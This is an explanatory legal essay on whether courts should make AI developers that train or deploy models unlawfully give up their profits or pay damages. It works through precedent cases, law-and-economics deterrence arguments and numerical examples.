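# Taking the profits of unlawful AI training and deployment: disgorgement compared with damages

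## Damages, restitution and disgorgement

When a court finds that a company broke the law to build or sell an artificial intelligence (AI) model, it must decide what the company owes. It can award damages, which compensate the victim for the loss the company caused. Or it can order the company to give up the profit it made by breaking the law, a remedy called disgorgement in the United States and an account of profits in England. The two sums can differ greatly, and scholars disagree about which remedy better deters other developers from breaking the law.

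The best-known ongoing dispute is a copyright case in which the New York Times is suing OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and Microsoft for copying millions of its articles to train language models. According to *Disgorgement & Destruction* (Roberts, 2026), the remedies the newspaper seeks include compensation, fixed sums under the copyright statute, the defendants' profits, and the destruction of every model and training set that contains its work. OpenAI argues that training is fair use, meaning copying that American copyright law permits without the owner's consent.

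Copying is only one of the wrongs at issue. Training on unlicensed data, which the Times alleges, means training a model on text, images or other material without the owner's agreement where the law requires it. Unlawful use means using a model for a purpose the law forbids, however its maker built it. Texas, for example, accused Meta, the owner of Facebook, of unlawfully using facial recognition software, and Meta settled for $1.4 billion. Bypassing safeguards means getting around the barriers a developer has put around its model, for instance to make it answer requests it would otherwise refuse, or to collect its answers and train a rival model on them.

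### Paying for the loss

Rogers (2007), a law professor at Boston College, reduces tort law (the law of civil wrongs such as assault or trespass) to the principle that people must not harm others without justification, and that those who do must pay compensation for the harm. Contract law is similar, but the payment puts the victim in the position she would have been in if the other side had kept its promise. In both, the court starts from the victim's loss. Money that compensates for a proven loss is called "actual" or "compensatory" damages, and people who compare ways of deterring wrongs also call liability measured this way "harm-based".

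Some losses are hard to prove. When a developer copies a news archive, the original remains intact, and its owner may struggle to show which subscriptions it lost as a result. In some fields, legislatures have addressed this problem with statutory damages, which victims can claim without proving any loss. The court sets the sum per violation within a range fixed by law. Courts award punitive damages on top of compensation to punish the defendant, and can increase them because the conduct was especially bad or because the defendant is so rich that a smaller sum would have little effect.

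### Giving up the gain

Restitution is based on the defendant's gain. Rogers gives the example of a man who sells the bat Babe Ruth used for his last home run and decides to give the $250,000 to the Baseball Hall of Fame, but posts the cash to the Basketball Hall of Fame by mistake. The museum has harmed nobody and broken no promise, yet it has to give the money back, and English courts were deciding such cases that way by the mid-seventeenth century. The claim rests on unjust enrichment, because the museum holds a benefit, gained at someone else's expense, that it ought not to keep. Usage varies, and Rogers uses "restitution" for both the claim and the remedy, though he concedes that there is much to be said for using separate terms. In *Developments in the Law* (2020), the Harvard Law Review called for a revival of this neglected branch of law, as an obligation on a par with contract and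 tort.

Restitution covers a range of sums, some of them modest. A doctor who treats an unconscious stranger can recover the reasonable value of the treatment, even if the patient dies. In a Virginia case of 1946, a coal company had the right to run a railway across a man's land for coal from one particular tract, but also used it to haul coal from other tracts. The landowner admitted that the extra use had done him almost no harm, but he recovered $500 as its fair value. Lawyers also call a fair price of this kind a reasonable royalty or a hypothetical licence fee, and it is at the lower end of what restitution can award.

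Disgorgement is the most severe of these remedies, because the wrongdoer must hand over the net profits of the wrong. In 1936 a Kentucky court heard a case against a man who had opened a cave to tourists. About a third of the cave ran under his neighbour's land. The neighbour could not enter the cave from his own property and had lost nothing, but the court awarded him a third of the profits.

The choice of measure often makes no difference. If a thief steals $100, the victim's loss and the thief's gain are both $100, as Laycock, Murphy and colleagues (2026) point out in *Brief of Remedies and Restitution Scholars*. The measures differ when the wrongdoer gains more than the victim loses. The Kentucky cave is the extreme case, because the wrongdoer gained and the victim lost nothing.

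Whether a court may take profits in that extreme case was an open question in American securities law until June 2026, when the Supreme Court settled it unanimously in *Sripetch v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2026). Ongkaruck Sripetch had run fraudulent schemes with the shares of at least 20 small companies, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock-market regulator, wanted more than $4.1 million of the proceeds. Sripetch objected that the SEC had no evidence that investors had lost money. The justices held that it needed none, and cited the cave and the coal railway among their reasons. They reasoned that when a wrong enriches one person without making another poorer, a court can either return the wrongdoer to his earlier position by taking the gain, or let him keep it because the victim is no worse off. Courts have traditionally taken the gain. The claimant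 must still show that the defendant violated a right of hers.

Kull (2003), in *Restitution's Outlaws*, argues that disgorgement is not in itself punishment, even when it takes more than the victim lost. Kull concedes that it shares a rationale with punitive damages, since both are meant for conduct that the prospect of paying ordinary damages would not stop, and both leave the victim with a windfall. But disgorgement is limited to the wrongdoer's gain, which the court estimates as closely as it can. However rich the defendant or bad the conduct, the court takes no more than that, and "the wrongdoer is left back where he started". Disgorgement is typically used against conscious wrongdoers, who knew that they were violating another's rights, or knew of the risk and went ahead.

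### What it changes that a remedy is equitable

American judges usually describe disgorgement as an equitable remedy. The label dates from a time when England and parts of the United States had two sets of courts. Common-law courts awarded damages. Courts of equity issued orders suited to the case when damages were inadequate, such as an injunction (an order to do something or stop doing it). England merged the two systems in 1875 and the American federal courts did so in 1938, but the label still matters to a defendant in several ways.

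Disgorgement is at the judge's discretion, and traditionally a claimant gets it only where damages are inadequate. In the 1970s Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book about the agency without the clearance his contract required. The government could not quantify its loss, and seeking punitive damages might have forced it to disclose the secrets it was protecting. In 1980 the Supreme Court awarded it the book's earnings instead. Roberts considers the Court's reasoning imperfect, but the case shows the kind of gap left by damages that equity traditionally fills.

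Equity does not impose penalties, which limits how much a court can order a defendant to disgorge. The Supreme Court's *Liu v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2020) arose from a couple who had raised nearly $27 million from foreign investors for a cancer-treatment centre and spent most of it on other things. The trial judge ordered them to give up everything they had raised, apart from the $234,899 still in the project's accounts. The justices sent the case back, holding that disgorgement could reach only net profits, so the lower courts had to deduct any legitimate expenses, and that the money should generally go to the victims. A developer that spent heavily on chips and engineers would argue that those costs should also be deducted.

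Whether a remedy is classed as legal or equitable also determines who sets the amount. The US Constitution guarantees a jury in the kinds of suits that common-law courts used to hear, including those for damages and penalties, but a judge alone can order an equitable remedy. Justice Clarence Thomas, who agreed with the outcome in *Sripetch*, wrote separately that the SEC's version of disgorgement is no longer equitable. He argued that defendants should have a jury because Congress has listed disgorgement in the securities statute separately from "equitable relief". The other justices assumed, without deciding, that the remedy was still equitable.

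### Nobody may profit from their own wrong

The principle behind these rules is much older than any of the statutes. In an English case from 1726, a trustee held a lease on behalf of a child. When the landlord refused to renew it for the child, the trustee took the lease for himself. Laycock and colleagues stress that the trustee had not caused the child to lose the lease. The judge still ordered him to account for every profit he had made from it since the renewal, while conceding that this might seem hard.

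The most famous American statement came from the New York Court of Appeals in *Riggs v. Palmer* (1889). Francis Palmer had made a will leaving small gifts to his two daughters and most of his estate, including his farm, to his grandson Elmer. In 1882 Elmer, who was sixteen and afraid that his grandfather would change his mind, poisoned him. A criminal court convicted Elmer of murder. He then claimed the farm, and the daughters sued to stop him.

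The will was valid, the statute on wills contained no exception for murderers, and two lower courts had ruled for Elmer. Judge Robert Earl, writing for the majority, admitted that the statute, read literally, gave Elmer the property. But he reasoned that the legislators could never have meant that, and that in any event general maxims of the common law govern how every statute operates, including that no one may profit from his own fraud or "acquire property by his own crime". Elmer lost his inheritance. Earl answered the complaint that this was a second punishment by saying that the judgment "takes from him no property" and merely keeps him from acquiring any by murder.

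Judge Gray dissented on that point. He argued that the criminal law had already fixed the penalty for the killing, and that judges had no authority to add to it or to write the dead man a new will. According to the Historical Society of the New York Courts in its history of the case, most American courts initially declined to follow the decision because they worried about judges overstepping their role. The society now calls it a bedrock principle of New York law. The two judges' disagreement over whether removing a wrongful gain adds to a punishment or only cancels a reward continues in the debate over disgorgement.

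By 2011 a Restatement had stated the principle formally. The American Law Institute, a private body of lawyers, publishes Restatements, which set out case law as rules. They do not bind courts, but judges rely on them heavily. Section 3 of the Restatement (Third) of Restitution and Unjust Enrichment reads: "A person is not permitted to profit by his own wrong." Under the official comment, a claimant may therefore recover more than a provable loss. Kull, who led the drafting, told the Institute in 2005 that people had been repeating the idea for millennia and that section 3 stated it more formally.

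Section 3 leaves open what counts as a wrong. Kull and the other drafters held that other bodies of law, such as property and copyright, settle that question, and that restitution then decides what happens to the gain. Rogers criticised this approach because he thinks the idea of unjust enrichment can help to show which conduct is wrongful. On the drafters' view, an AI developer whose training turns out to be fair use owes nothing under section 3, because it has violated no copyright. Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan, in *Generative AI Training as Unjust Enrichment* (2025), treat unjust enrichment as a claim that can stand without copyright, but they would have developers pay a fair price, not their whole profit.

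### One archive, three judgments

A remedy deters unlawful conduct when it makes acting lawfully more profitable. A hypothetical case shows how the remedies differ in this respect. A developer wants a large archive of text, but the owner refuses to license it. The developer takes the archive anyway, trains a model on it, and earns $100m after expenses. Without the archive, it would have lawfully sold a weaker model and earned $60m. The owner loses $10m in sales.

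| What the court orders | Developer pays | Developer keeps | Compared with the lawful $60m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damages | $10m | $90m | $30m better off |
| Disgorgement of the extra profit | $40m | $60m | no difference |
| Disgorgement of all profit | $100m | nothing | $60m worse off |

Damages make the owner whole but still leave the developer better off for having taken the archive. Any payment above $40m, whatever its name, would leave the developer worse off. Punitive damages of $31m on top of the $10m would be enough. Taking the extra profit leaves the developer no better or worse off than if it had never taken the archive, and even that assumes that the owner finds out, sues and wins every time.

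These figures make gain-based remedies look stronger because the gain from the archive is four times the loss. If the owner had instead lost $50m, damages alone would leave the developer worse off than if it had obeyed the law, and disgorgement of the extra profit would take $10m less than damages.

The two disgorgement figures differ because they assume different starting points, and Kull's phrase about leaving the wrongdoer where he started does not settle which to use. If the starting point is what the developer would have earned lawfully, it should keep $60m. If it is the day before the developer trained the model, it should keep nothing. The second approach matches how courts treat murdering heirs, who get no credit for what might have happened otherwise. Kull notes that such an heir cannot argue that the victim was old and the money would soon have been his anyway. The first approach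 finds support in section 51 of the Restatement, which Schulp quotes in *Liu v. SEC*. Its aim is to remove the profit from wrongdoing while avoiding a penalty as far as possible, and a developer left $60m worse off than if it had acted lawfully will call that a penalty.

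## The case for taking the wrongdoer's profits

In the archive example, a developer that paid full damages was still $30m better off than if it had obeyed the law. Supporters of disgorgement think a deliberate wrongdoer should never come out ahead. Kull defended the remedy years before the Restatement appeared, and Roberts has applied the argument to AI developers. In 2002, Ofer Grosskopf of Tel Aviv University published a book in Hebrew on using the law of unjust enrichment to protect the rules of competition.

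### When damages become a price

A company that only has to pay for the harm it causes can treat the payment as a business cost. Kull writes that courts take conscious wrongdoers' gains so that invading another person's rights cannot be "profitable notwithstanding a liability for damages".

In 2015 the Supreme Court decided a case in which Nebraska had taken river water that belonged to Kansas under an agreement between the states, and had probably gained several times what Kansas lost. The Court reasoned that if Nebraska owed only damages, it could ignore the agreement for as long as it was willing to pay. It therefore ordered Nebraska to give up $1.8m of its profits on top of the damages, which raised the total by about half. Although the Court accepted the argument for taking profits, it did not take all of them. *The Equipoise Effect* (Huang, 2016) notes that the two sums together were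 still considerably less than Nebraska had gained.

In *Unjust Enrichment by Algorithm*, Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan (2023) apply the same reasoning to social media. They expect platforms to stop promoting harmful content only when it is no longer profitable.

Huang's own argument exposes a weakness in taking only the wrongdoer's extra profit. Losing the exact gain leaves the wrongdoer no worse off than obeying the law, so deterrence depends on something else, such as legal costs or lost opportunities. Uncertainty about the remedy weakens deterrence further. Suppose the archive developer sees an even chance that the court will take its $40m of extra profit and an even chance that it will award only damages. On average the developer expects to end up $15m ahead of the lawful course, so it takes the archive, just as it would if it faced damages alone. If the court might instead take the whole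 $100m, the same even chance leaves the developer expecting to be $15m worse off, so it doesn't take the archive.

### Large gains, tiny losses

Damages also fail when nobody can prove a loss. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, accused the company formerly called Weight Watchers of unlawfully collecting children's names, phone numbers, weights and eating habits through an app. Roberts points out that the children probably suffered no provable economic loss, however much the company earned from their data.

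Adults have the same difficulty. Hu (2023), in *Mainstreaming Unjust Enrichment and Restitution in Data Security Law*, calls it "notoriously difficult" for victims of data breaches to win class actions. However, according to Gergen in *Unjust Enrichment in the USA*, a federal court held in a case about Facebook's internet tracking that people may sue for the profit the company made by misusing their data, even if they cannot show that the misuse harmed them.

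In a hypothetical case, a company earns $40m from data it took from 50 million people, each of whom loses ten cents. Compensating everyone would cost the company $5m and leave it $35m ahead. Disgorgement would take that gain too, but it would still need a class action or a regulator to bring the claim, because each person's share of the profit is only 80 cents, too little to sue over. But it would make the claim simpler, because the lawyers could prove the company's profit once instead of proving 50 million separate losses.

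### Making the taker ask first

In a 1983 copyright case, Judge Richard Posner argued that taking an infringer's profit makes a would-be infringer negotiate with the owner "rather than bypass the market". If the infringer owed only the owner's loss, it could use the work without permission and leave a court to set the price later. Posner added that the infringer's gain might exceed the owner's loss, especially the loss as courts measure it. An encyclopedia entry on FindLaw similarly lists deterring "the conscious bypassing of available market options" among the ideas behind the phrase "unjust enrichment".

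If the owner in the archive example is now willing to sell, a licence could benefit both sides. The archive adds $40m to the developer's profit and costs the owner $10m in sales, so both would gain from any fee between those sums. If the court would award only damages, the developer has no reason to pay more than $10m, and the owner has no reason to accept less. If the court would take the extra profit, the developer does at least as well by paying any fee up to $40m. The remedy therefore works best when it leads the developer to buy a licence, so that no court has to order it.

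This argument depends on the developer being able to ask for permission. The New York Times is easy to find, and Roberts thinks that pressing for strong remedies may reopen its negotiations with OpenAI or force a licence. But a developer that trains on text by millions of unknown people cannot bargain with each of them. When bargaining is impossible, courts often award only a fair price in restitution, as they do for a doctor who treats an unconscious stranger.

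### A third of a cave

The Kentucky cave case shows how a court can work out an award when the defendant has gained but the plaintiff has lost nothing. L.P. Edwards discovered a cave under his land and named it the Great Onyx Cave. He advertised it along the roads, built a hotel near its mouth and charged tourists to go in. In 1928 his neighbour, F.P. Lee, sued him, claiming that part of the route lay under Lee's property. A court-ordered survey found that 2,048.60 of the 6,449.88 feet of cave that tourists walked belonged to Lee.

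Edwards replied that Lee had only "a hole in the ground", some 360 feet down, which Lee could enter only through Edwards's land, could not rent to anyone else, and would get back undamaged. In *Edwards v. Lee's Administrator* (1936), the Kentucky Court of Appeals awarded a share of the profits anyway. Trespassers on land usually owe rent, but the judges reasoned that rent is only a convenient estimate of the profit the land itself yields. Because there was no sensible rent to use in this case, they based the award directly on the profit. They also found that Edwards had trespassed knowingly.

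The trial judge found that net profits rose from $3,090.31 in 1925 to $24,551.96 in 1929. He also counted all of 1930, although Edwards stopped showing Lee's section during that year, so the appeal judges cut the 1930 figure from $23,340.51 to $17,240.97. With that correction, profits for the six years total $70,844, and a third of that is about $23,600, before interest at 6%. Lee's section measured a little under 32% of the route, which would have given him about $22,500. But the appeal judges thought a third was fair, because 12 of the 31 sights that Edwards advertised were on Lee's side, along with an underground river that may have been the main attraction.

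The award was moderate in other ways. Lee asked for a share of the gross takings because the trespass was deliberate, but the judges refused. They also excluded the hotel's profits, and Lee recovered nothing for 1923 and 1924 because nobody could prove what the cave had earned in those years. Edwards kept two-thirds of the tour profits. The judges did not ask how many tourists would have paid to see only Edwards's part of the cave. An AI developer would raise a similar question about what it would have earned from a lawful alternative.

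Training a model on someone's text resembles this, since the owner may have no loss to prove and the developer earns money by combining the text with many contributions of its own. But the differences are large. A surveyor could measure Lee's share in feet, while there is no comparable way to measure one newspaper's share of a language model. Lee could deal only with Edwards, whereas a newspaper can license its archive to several developers, so a court can find a market price without considering the developer's profits.

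Judge Thomas, who agreed with the result in the Kentucky case but not the reasoning, raised a problem that applies even more strongly to training data. If each landowner above the cave owned a separate segment, any of them could wall it off and ruin the attraction for everyone. Thomas would have made them joint owners of the whole cave, each with a share of the profits but no veto.

American copyright owners also face a legal obstacle that Lee did not. Sookman (2025) reports that in December 2025 a federal judge in New York, in the publisher Ziff Davis's case against OpenAI, confirmed earlier decisions that the Copyright Act pre-empts (displaces) unjust enrichment claims over the training of language models. Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan had taken the opposite view, arguing that training, unlike compiling the dataset, involves no act that copyright covers. If the New York view prevails, these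 owners would have to seek profits under the Copyright Act itself, which allows such awards, and Roberts's advice to plead unjust enrichment as an alternative would be of little use to them.

### The spy's royalties

The leading English case concerned a promise broken by George Blake, who worked for British intelligence from 1944 to 1961 and spied for the Soviet Union for much of that time. He was sentenced to 42 years in prison but escaped in 1966 and reached Moscow. In 1990 Jonathan Cape published his autobiography, for which it had agreed to pay advances of £150,000. Blake had already received about £60,000, which was beyond recovery, and the government sued for the remaining £90,000 or so. Nothing in the book was still confidential, so the government could show no financial loss. But the book broke an undertaking Blake had signed in 1944 not to disclose official information.

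In *Attorney General v. Blake and Another* (2000), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, awarded the unpaid money to the government. Counsel had found no earlier case in which a court openly ordered an account of profits for breach of contract. Lord Nicholls, who gave the main speech, called the award a modest step. English judges already ordered accounts of profits for copyright infringement and breach of confidence, while trespassers on land owed only a reasonable fee. He attributed that difference to "an accident of history".

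Lord Nicholls limited the taking of profits for breach of contract to exceptional cases. He suggested, as a general guide, asking whether the claimant had a legitimate interest in preventing the defendant's profitable activity, and so in taking the profit. He agreed that a cynical and deliberate breach was not enough by itself, and neither was the fact that the breach let the defendant make a better bargain elsewhere. Blake's case qualified because intelligence services depend on trust, and no officer should have a financial reason to break the promise of silence. Lord Hobhouse dissented, and the Law Gazette's *Chancery law* reported his warning of far-reaching consequences for commercial law.

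*Blake* therefore helps data owners less than it first seems. A developer that copies a website in breach of its terms of use has done exactly what the terms forbid, but Lord Nicholls said that this alone does not justify an account of profits. A hospital that shared patient records on a strict promise that nobody would train a model on them would have a better claim, since patients' trust depends on the promise. An owner whose copyright the developer has infringed does not need *Blake* in England, because an account of profits is already a standard remedy for infringement.

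### Is it a punishment?

Kull argues that disgorgement is not a punishment because it takes money the defendant had no right to make, as it did from Edwards and Blake. Kull contrasts this with the case of a Mr Edde, who declared his employer's Las Vegas winnings as his own so that the employer could avoid tax. Edde paid the tax, and the court refused to make the employer reimburse him. Kull calls this a punishment because it left Edde poorer than he began.

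Kull admits that courts often take more than the true gain because they resolve doubts against the wrongdoer. In 2000 a Wyoming court charged a defendant the full rental value of a road grader, although it had stood idle most of the time. Kull defends this practice by arguing that someone must bear the risk of a wrong estimate, and that it should not be the victim. Estimates of the gain from AI models will be so rough that resolving doubts against the wrongdoer could determine most of the award.

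The Supreme Court was less willing to separate disgorgement from punishment in *Kokesh v. SEC* (2017). It unanimously held that disgorgement as the SEC used it bore "all the hallmarks of a penalty" (quoted by the American Law Institute), so the time limit for seeking penalties applied. According to Roberts, one reason was that the SEC had used disgorgement to deter. This makes it harder to defend disgorgement as both a strong deterrent and not a punishment. Kull can hold both views only because courts are not allowed to raise the amount to increase deterrence.

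### Those who knew

In the comments to section 51 of the Restatement, which Schulp quotes, the drafters call removing the possibility of profit from conscious wrongdoing one of the "cornerstones" of restitution. They also concede that applying the remedy involves "sometimes intractable difficulties".

The arguments about price and permission also justify treating conscious wrongdoers more harshly than others. A threat can change only a choice that people know they are making, and people can ask permission only if they know the property belongs to someone else. In Kull's example, if a stranger improves your land by mistake, you owe at most the value that the work added, but if you knew of the mistake and watched the work go on, you owe its full cost. Similarly, an English court may not order an account of profits against a patent infringer who had no reasonable grounds to suppose that the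 patent existed.

The second half of the definition, which covers people who knew of a risk and went ahead, is a problem for AI developers. A developer may sincerely believe that training is fair use and still know that a court could disagree, and if the court does, the developer fits the definition. Supporters can reply that it chose to risk infringing other people's rights when it could have bought a licence. But almost every developer has heard of the lawsuits, so the rule would hardly distinguish an honest legal mistake from deliberate infringement. Roberts's narrower version requires sufficient proof of intentional wrongdoing, which seems the better test for training on public web pages while the law is unsettled. Either test would cover a developer that knowingly downloaded pirated books.

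### The claimant's windfall

If Lee lost nothing, it is not obvious why he should get $23,600. Lord Nicholls quoted another judge's remark that it is attractive to say that wrongdoers should not profit, but less obviously persuasive to conclude that the victim should have the money. *Reallocating Gains*, an article in the *European Review of Private Law*, similarly objects that deterrence explains why the defendant should pay but not why the claimant should receive the money.

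Tettenborn sets out the usual reply, that the law should discourage deliberate infringement even if claimants occasionally get a windfall. A windfall also gives victims a reason to sue when their loss alone would not pay for a lawyer. Sher proposes a compromise for civil wrongs in general, under which the victim gets her damages plus half of the additional net profit. In the archive example, the developer would pay $25m or $30m, depending on whether the $10m of damages is subtracted from the extra profit before it is halved. Either way, the developer would still be at least $10m better off for having broken the law, so the compromise reduces the windfall but gives up the deterrence. Sher also discusses moving to full disgorgement when the taking is intentional.

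The objection is harder to answer for training data because there are so many possible claimants. The first newspaper to win cannot take a developer's entire profit if thousands of other owners' works contributed to it. In Lee's case, the Kentucky court awarded him only his share of the profits.

### The cost to innovation

Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan warn that injunctions and high statutory damages could stop AI development completely. The US Department of Justice made a similar argument in a statement filed on September 1, 2026, in the litigation over OpenAI's training. It said that restricting access to training material could slow science, weaken the economy and let China overtake the United States, according to *Does Copyright Law Lose to National Security* (2026).

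The department was arguing about whether training is unlawful, but a court considers profits only after deciding that it is. Disgorgement is then gentler on a new industry than some of the alternatives. It takes net profit, so the bill cannot exceed what the developer has earned from the wrong, whereas statutory damages grow with the number of works. Franzoni and Kaushik (2022) offer some theoretical support. In their model of trade secret theft between competing firms, making the thief give up its gain created less incentive to steal than making it pay the owner's lost profits. It also did less damage to the market, but the owners of the secrets were better off with lost profits.

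The objection still has some force when projects are risky. Suppose a developer trains two models on unlicensed data, and one earns $40m while the other loses $40m. A court that takes the profit from the first and ignores the second leaves the developer with a $40m loss instead of breaking even. A company that expects this will avoid uses of data that might turn out to be lawful.

A court limited to net profit would find nothing to take from a developer that spends more than it earns, even if the developer is worth billions of dollars. In its complaint, The Times measures OpenAI's gain partly by the company's valuation, which it puts at up to $90 billion.

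## The case that damages deter better

Supporters of disgorgement assume that a court can work out what the wrongdoer gained. In *Should Liability Be Based on the Harm to the Victim* (1993, published in a journal in 1994), Polinsky and Shavell examined what happens when the court gets that figure slightly wrong, and concluded that courts should generally charge wrongdoers for the harm they cause instead. Later writers on both sides have had to respond to the article.

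### Fifty dollars of profit

Polinsky and Shavell call an act undesirable when the person who commits it gains less than the victim loses. If courts measured gains and losses correctly, either damages or disgorgement would stop such acts. Someone who could gain $1,000 by causing $10,000 of harm would lose $9,000 if she had to pay for the harm, and would have no reason to go ahead if she had to hand over the $1,000 or a little more.

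Now suppose the court values her $1,000 gain at $950. She keeps $50, so the act is still profitable whether the victim loses $2,000 or $200,000, because disgorgement doesn't depend on the harm. With damages, the court could miss nine-tenths of a $200,000 loss and she would still owe $20,000, twenty times her gain.

Errors about harm also lead to smaller losses than errors about gain when they change someone's decision. If a court values a $1,000 loss at $950 when setting damages, the only undesirable acts that become profitable are those with a gain between the two figures, and each does at most $50 more harm than good. If a court ordering disgorgement values a $1,000 gain at $950, the defendant keeps $50 and may go ahead with an act that causes $200,000 of harm, a net loss of $199,000.

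An AI developer could be in the same position. Suppose it saves $1m by not removing patients' names from medical records before training, and the model then reveals enough of them to cause $50m of harm. If a court orders the developer to give up the saving but values it at $950,000, the developer keeps $50,000. Damages would deter the developer even if the court counted only a tenth of the harm, because $5m is still five times the saving.

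Gains are sometimes easier to measure than harm. A regulator can look up the price of the pollution controls that a factory failed to install, but may struggle to value the resulting illness. Even then, Polinsky and Shavell think it may be better to base liability on a rough estimate of the harm, since the estimate will usually be large enough to deter when the harm is large.

### A million people

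In Polinsky and Shavell's model, each person knows the gain and the harm from an act, but the court measures both with errors that average zero. The court applies a negligence rule, holding someone liable only if it measures the gain as smaller than the harm. That person then pays either the measured gain or the measured harm, depending on the remedy. Polinsky and Shavell judge each remedy by welfare, the total gain from the acts people go ahead with minus the total harm.

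They first assumed that people know in advance what mistakes the court will make. The remedies then lead to different choices only when the court undervalues someone's gain and the true gain is less than the court's estimate of the harm. That person goes ahead under disgorgement and holds back under damages. Holding back is usually better, but the court may have overestimated the harm of a worthwhile act, so neither remedy is better in every case.

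To see how much the difference matters, they simulated a million people whose gains were spread evenly from $1 to $100. Harms were spread the same way, independently of the gains.

| Largest error about gain | Largest error about harm | Welfare if people give up gains | Welfare if people pay damages |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | $16.665m | $16.665m |
| $1 | $1 | $11.270m (down 32%) | $16.658m (down less than 1%) |
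| $1 | $25 | $10.795m (down 35%) | $15.948m (down 4%) |

A one-dollar error has such a large effect because only its direction matters. If the court is equally likely to estimate a gain a dollar too low, exactly right or a dollar too high, it undervalues about a third of the gains, and nearly everyone whose gain it undervalues goes ahead. The whole $16.665m would be lost if everyone whose act did more harm than good went ahead. About a third of them do, so about a third of it is lost. Making the errors smaller would not help much if the court still guessed low as often.

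The advantage of damages is clearer when people cannot predict the court's mistakes, which is closer to a developer's position before a lawsuit. Let *g* be the true gain, *h* the true harm and *p* the chance that the court finds negligence. Let *G* and *H* be the average gain and harm that the court assesses when it finds negligence. It does so only when it assesses the gain as smaller than the harm, so *G* is always less than *H*. The expected payment is *pG* under disgorgement and *pH* under damages. The two remedies lead to different choices only if *g* lies between these amounts, where damages deter the act and disgorgement does not. Every such act does more harm than good, because *pH* cannot exceed *h*.

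Disgorgement can also fail to deter when the court measures the gain perfectly, if the act only sometimes causes harm. In another of their examples, an act brings a gain of $100 and has an even chance of causing $500 of harm. If the court takes the gain only when harm occurs, the wrongdoer expects to pay $50 and goes ahead. Under damages she expects to pay $250, which is more than she gains, so she is deterred.

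### A margin for error

Polinsky and Shavell admit that the fifty-dollar problem disappears if the court takes somewhat more than the gain. They suggest that, under a negligence rule, taking the gain plus a safety margin might even be better than awarding damages, because smaller awards cost less to litigate. They note that in American injury cases other than car accidents, legal fees and related expenses came to nearly a dollar for every dollar of liability.

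In practice, disgorgement often already includes a margin for error, because defendants pay their own lawyers and, as Kull found, courts resolve doubts about the amount against conscious wrongdoers. Taking all the profit leaves a much wider margin than taking only the extra profit. In the archive example, a court that meant to take the developer's whole $100m would have to miss more than $60m of it before the developer did better than by obeying the law. If the court meant to take only the extra $40m, missing one dollar would be enough. The argument from error is therefore a strong objection to taking only the extra profit, but a much weaker one to taking all of it.

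Cooter and Porat's *Disgorgement Damages for Accidents* (2015) answers the point about harm that only sometimes happens by dividing the wrongdoer's gain by the probability of liability. In their example, a doctor skips a $20 precaution, a patient suffers $1,000 of harm, and there is a one in ten chance that a court will hold the doctor liable. The doctor would be charged $200 if held liable, and so would expect to pay, on average, the $20 saved. Cooter and Porat would adopt this rule where courts can measure the saving more easily than the loss and the incentives are better on balance. But this measure, again, only cancels the gain. If the court valued the precaution at $19, the doctor would expect to pay $19 and would save a dollar by skipping it.

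Polinsky and Shavell concede that smaller awards have another advantage, because victims who expect less than full compensation take more care. A publisher that could recover its whole loss from any developer would have little reason to block the programs that copy its pages. Polinsky and Shavell give this advantage little weight because courts already limit what victims can recover if they made no reasonable effort to avoid the harm.

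### Acts worth more than they cost

A wide safety margin is a drawback when the act is worth doing. Polinsky and Shavell's second argument concerns strict liability, under which someone who causes harm must pay however careful she was. If she must pay damages, she acts exactly when her gain exceeds the harm, which is the best outcome. If she must give up her gain, she has no reason to act, even when the act would do far more good than harm.

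Cooter and Porat (2019), in *Torts and Restitution*, illustrate this with another doctor. A test costs $200 and would prevent $100 of harmful side effects, so it is better not to do it. A doctor who owes damages skips the test and pays the patient $100. A doctor who must give up the $200 saved does the test, which wastes $100. The problem doesn't arise under a negligence rule, because a court would not blame the doctor for skipping a test that costs more than it saves.

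In the archive example, a developer facing damages takes the archive, pays for the owner's loss and ends up $30m ahead. If the court will take the entire profit, the developer leaves the archive alone and nobody gets the $30m. Customers also lose if the better model would have been worth more to them than its price. This is the economic case for letting developers train and making them pay for the owners' losses.

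How well this argument fits copyright depends partly on fair use. A developer that copies protected work without a defence infringes copyright however careful it was, so liability is closer to strict liability than to negligence. Fair use partly resembles a negligence test, because judges consider both the purpose of the copying and its effect on the owner's market. If they excused every use whose benefits exceeded its harm, only undesirable copying would remain unlawful, and taking the profits would discourage nothing worthwhile. But judges do not simply compare benefits with losses, and a developer has to guess how they will rule.

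Posner's argument against bypassing the market supports the opposite conclusion. In *Punitive Damages, Social Norms, and Economic Analysis*, Cooter (1999) explains that the law makes you buy golf clubs rather than take them because a market can determine their value to the owner more cheaply than a court can. When the law forbids an act outright, Cooter argues, courts should start from the wrongdoer's gain and take more than that, since the aim is to stop the act. Much of the disagreement over AI training is about whether copying without permission is like taking the golf clubs or like skipping the test.

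When one actor's conduct affects many people, Cooter and Porat explain, a rule requiring everyone's consent would let each of them hold out for a high price and block worthwhile activities. The law therefore lets the actor go ahead and pay. Training on the writing of millions of people looks like such a case, but holding out is less of a danger than it would be for, say, a railway that needs every plot along its route, because a developer can leave out any one author with little effect. The obstacle is the cost of finding and dealing with so many owners, which licensing their work in bulk would reduce.

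### Losses that courts miss

Polinsky and Shavell assume that courts overestimate harm as much as they underestimate it. Cooter lists several kinds of harm that courts may leave out or only partly compensate, including economic losses, emotional distress and exposure to risk. Sher (2017), in *The Best Welfare Point*, argues that courts' errors systematically favour one side, partly because the two sides differ in litigation costs and information. A company that expects the errors to favour it has a reason to harm too many people.

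Suppose the archive owner's true loss is $50m but it can prove only $10m. The developer gains $40m, pays $10m and goes ahead, although the two parties together end up $10m worse off. Polinsky and Shavell's result depends on the court counting a loss larger than the gain. If the harm is a hundred times the gain, damages can still deter the developer even when the court misses most of the harm, but if the harm is only slightly larger than the gain, a small undercount can make the unlawful use profitable.

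Huang proposes in *The Equipoise Effect* that courts use disgorgement in some of the cases where they cannot measure harm. As the archive example showed, a developer facing an even chance of damages or loss of its extra profit makes the same choice as if it faced damages alone. If *g* is the extra profit, *r* the damages and *q* the chance that the court awards damages, the developer expects to make *q*(*g* − *r*), which is positive or negative exactly when *g* − *r* is. This is an advantage for people who prefer damages, because a court can use disgorgement some of the time and still let worthwhile acts go ahead.

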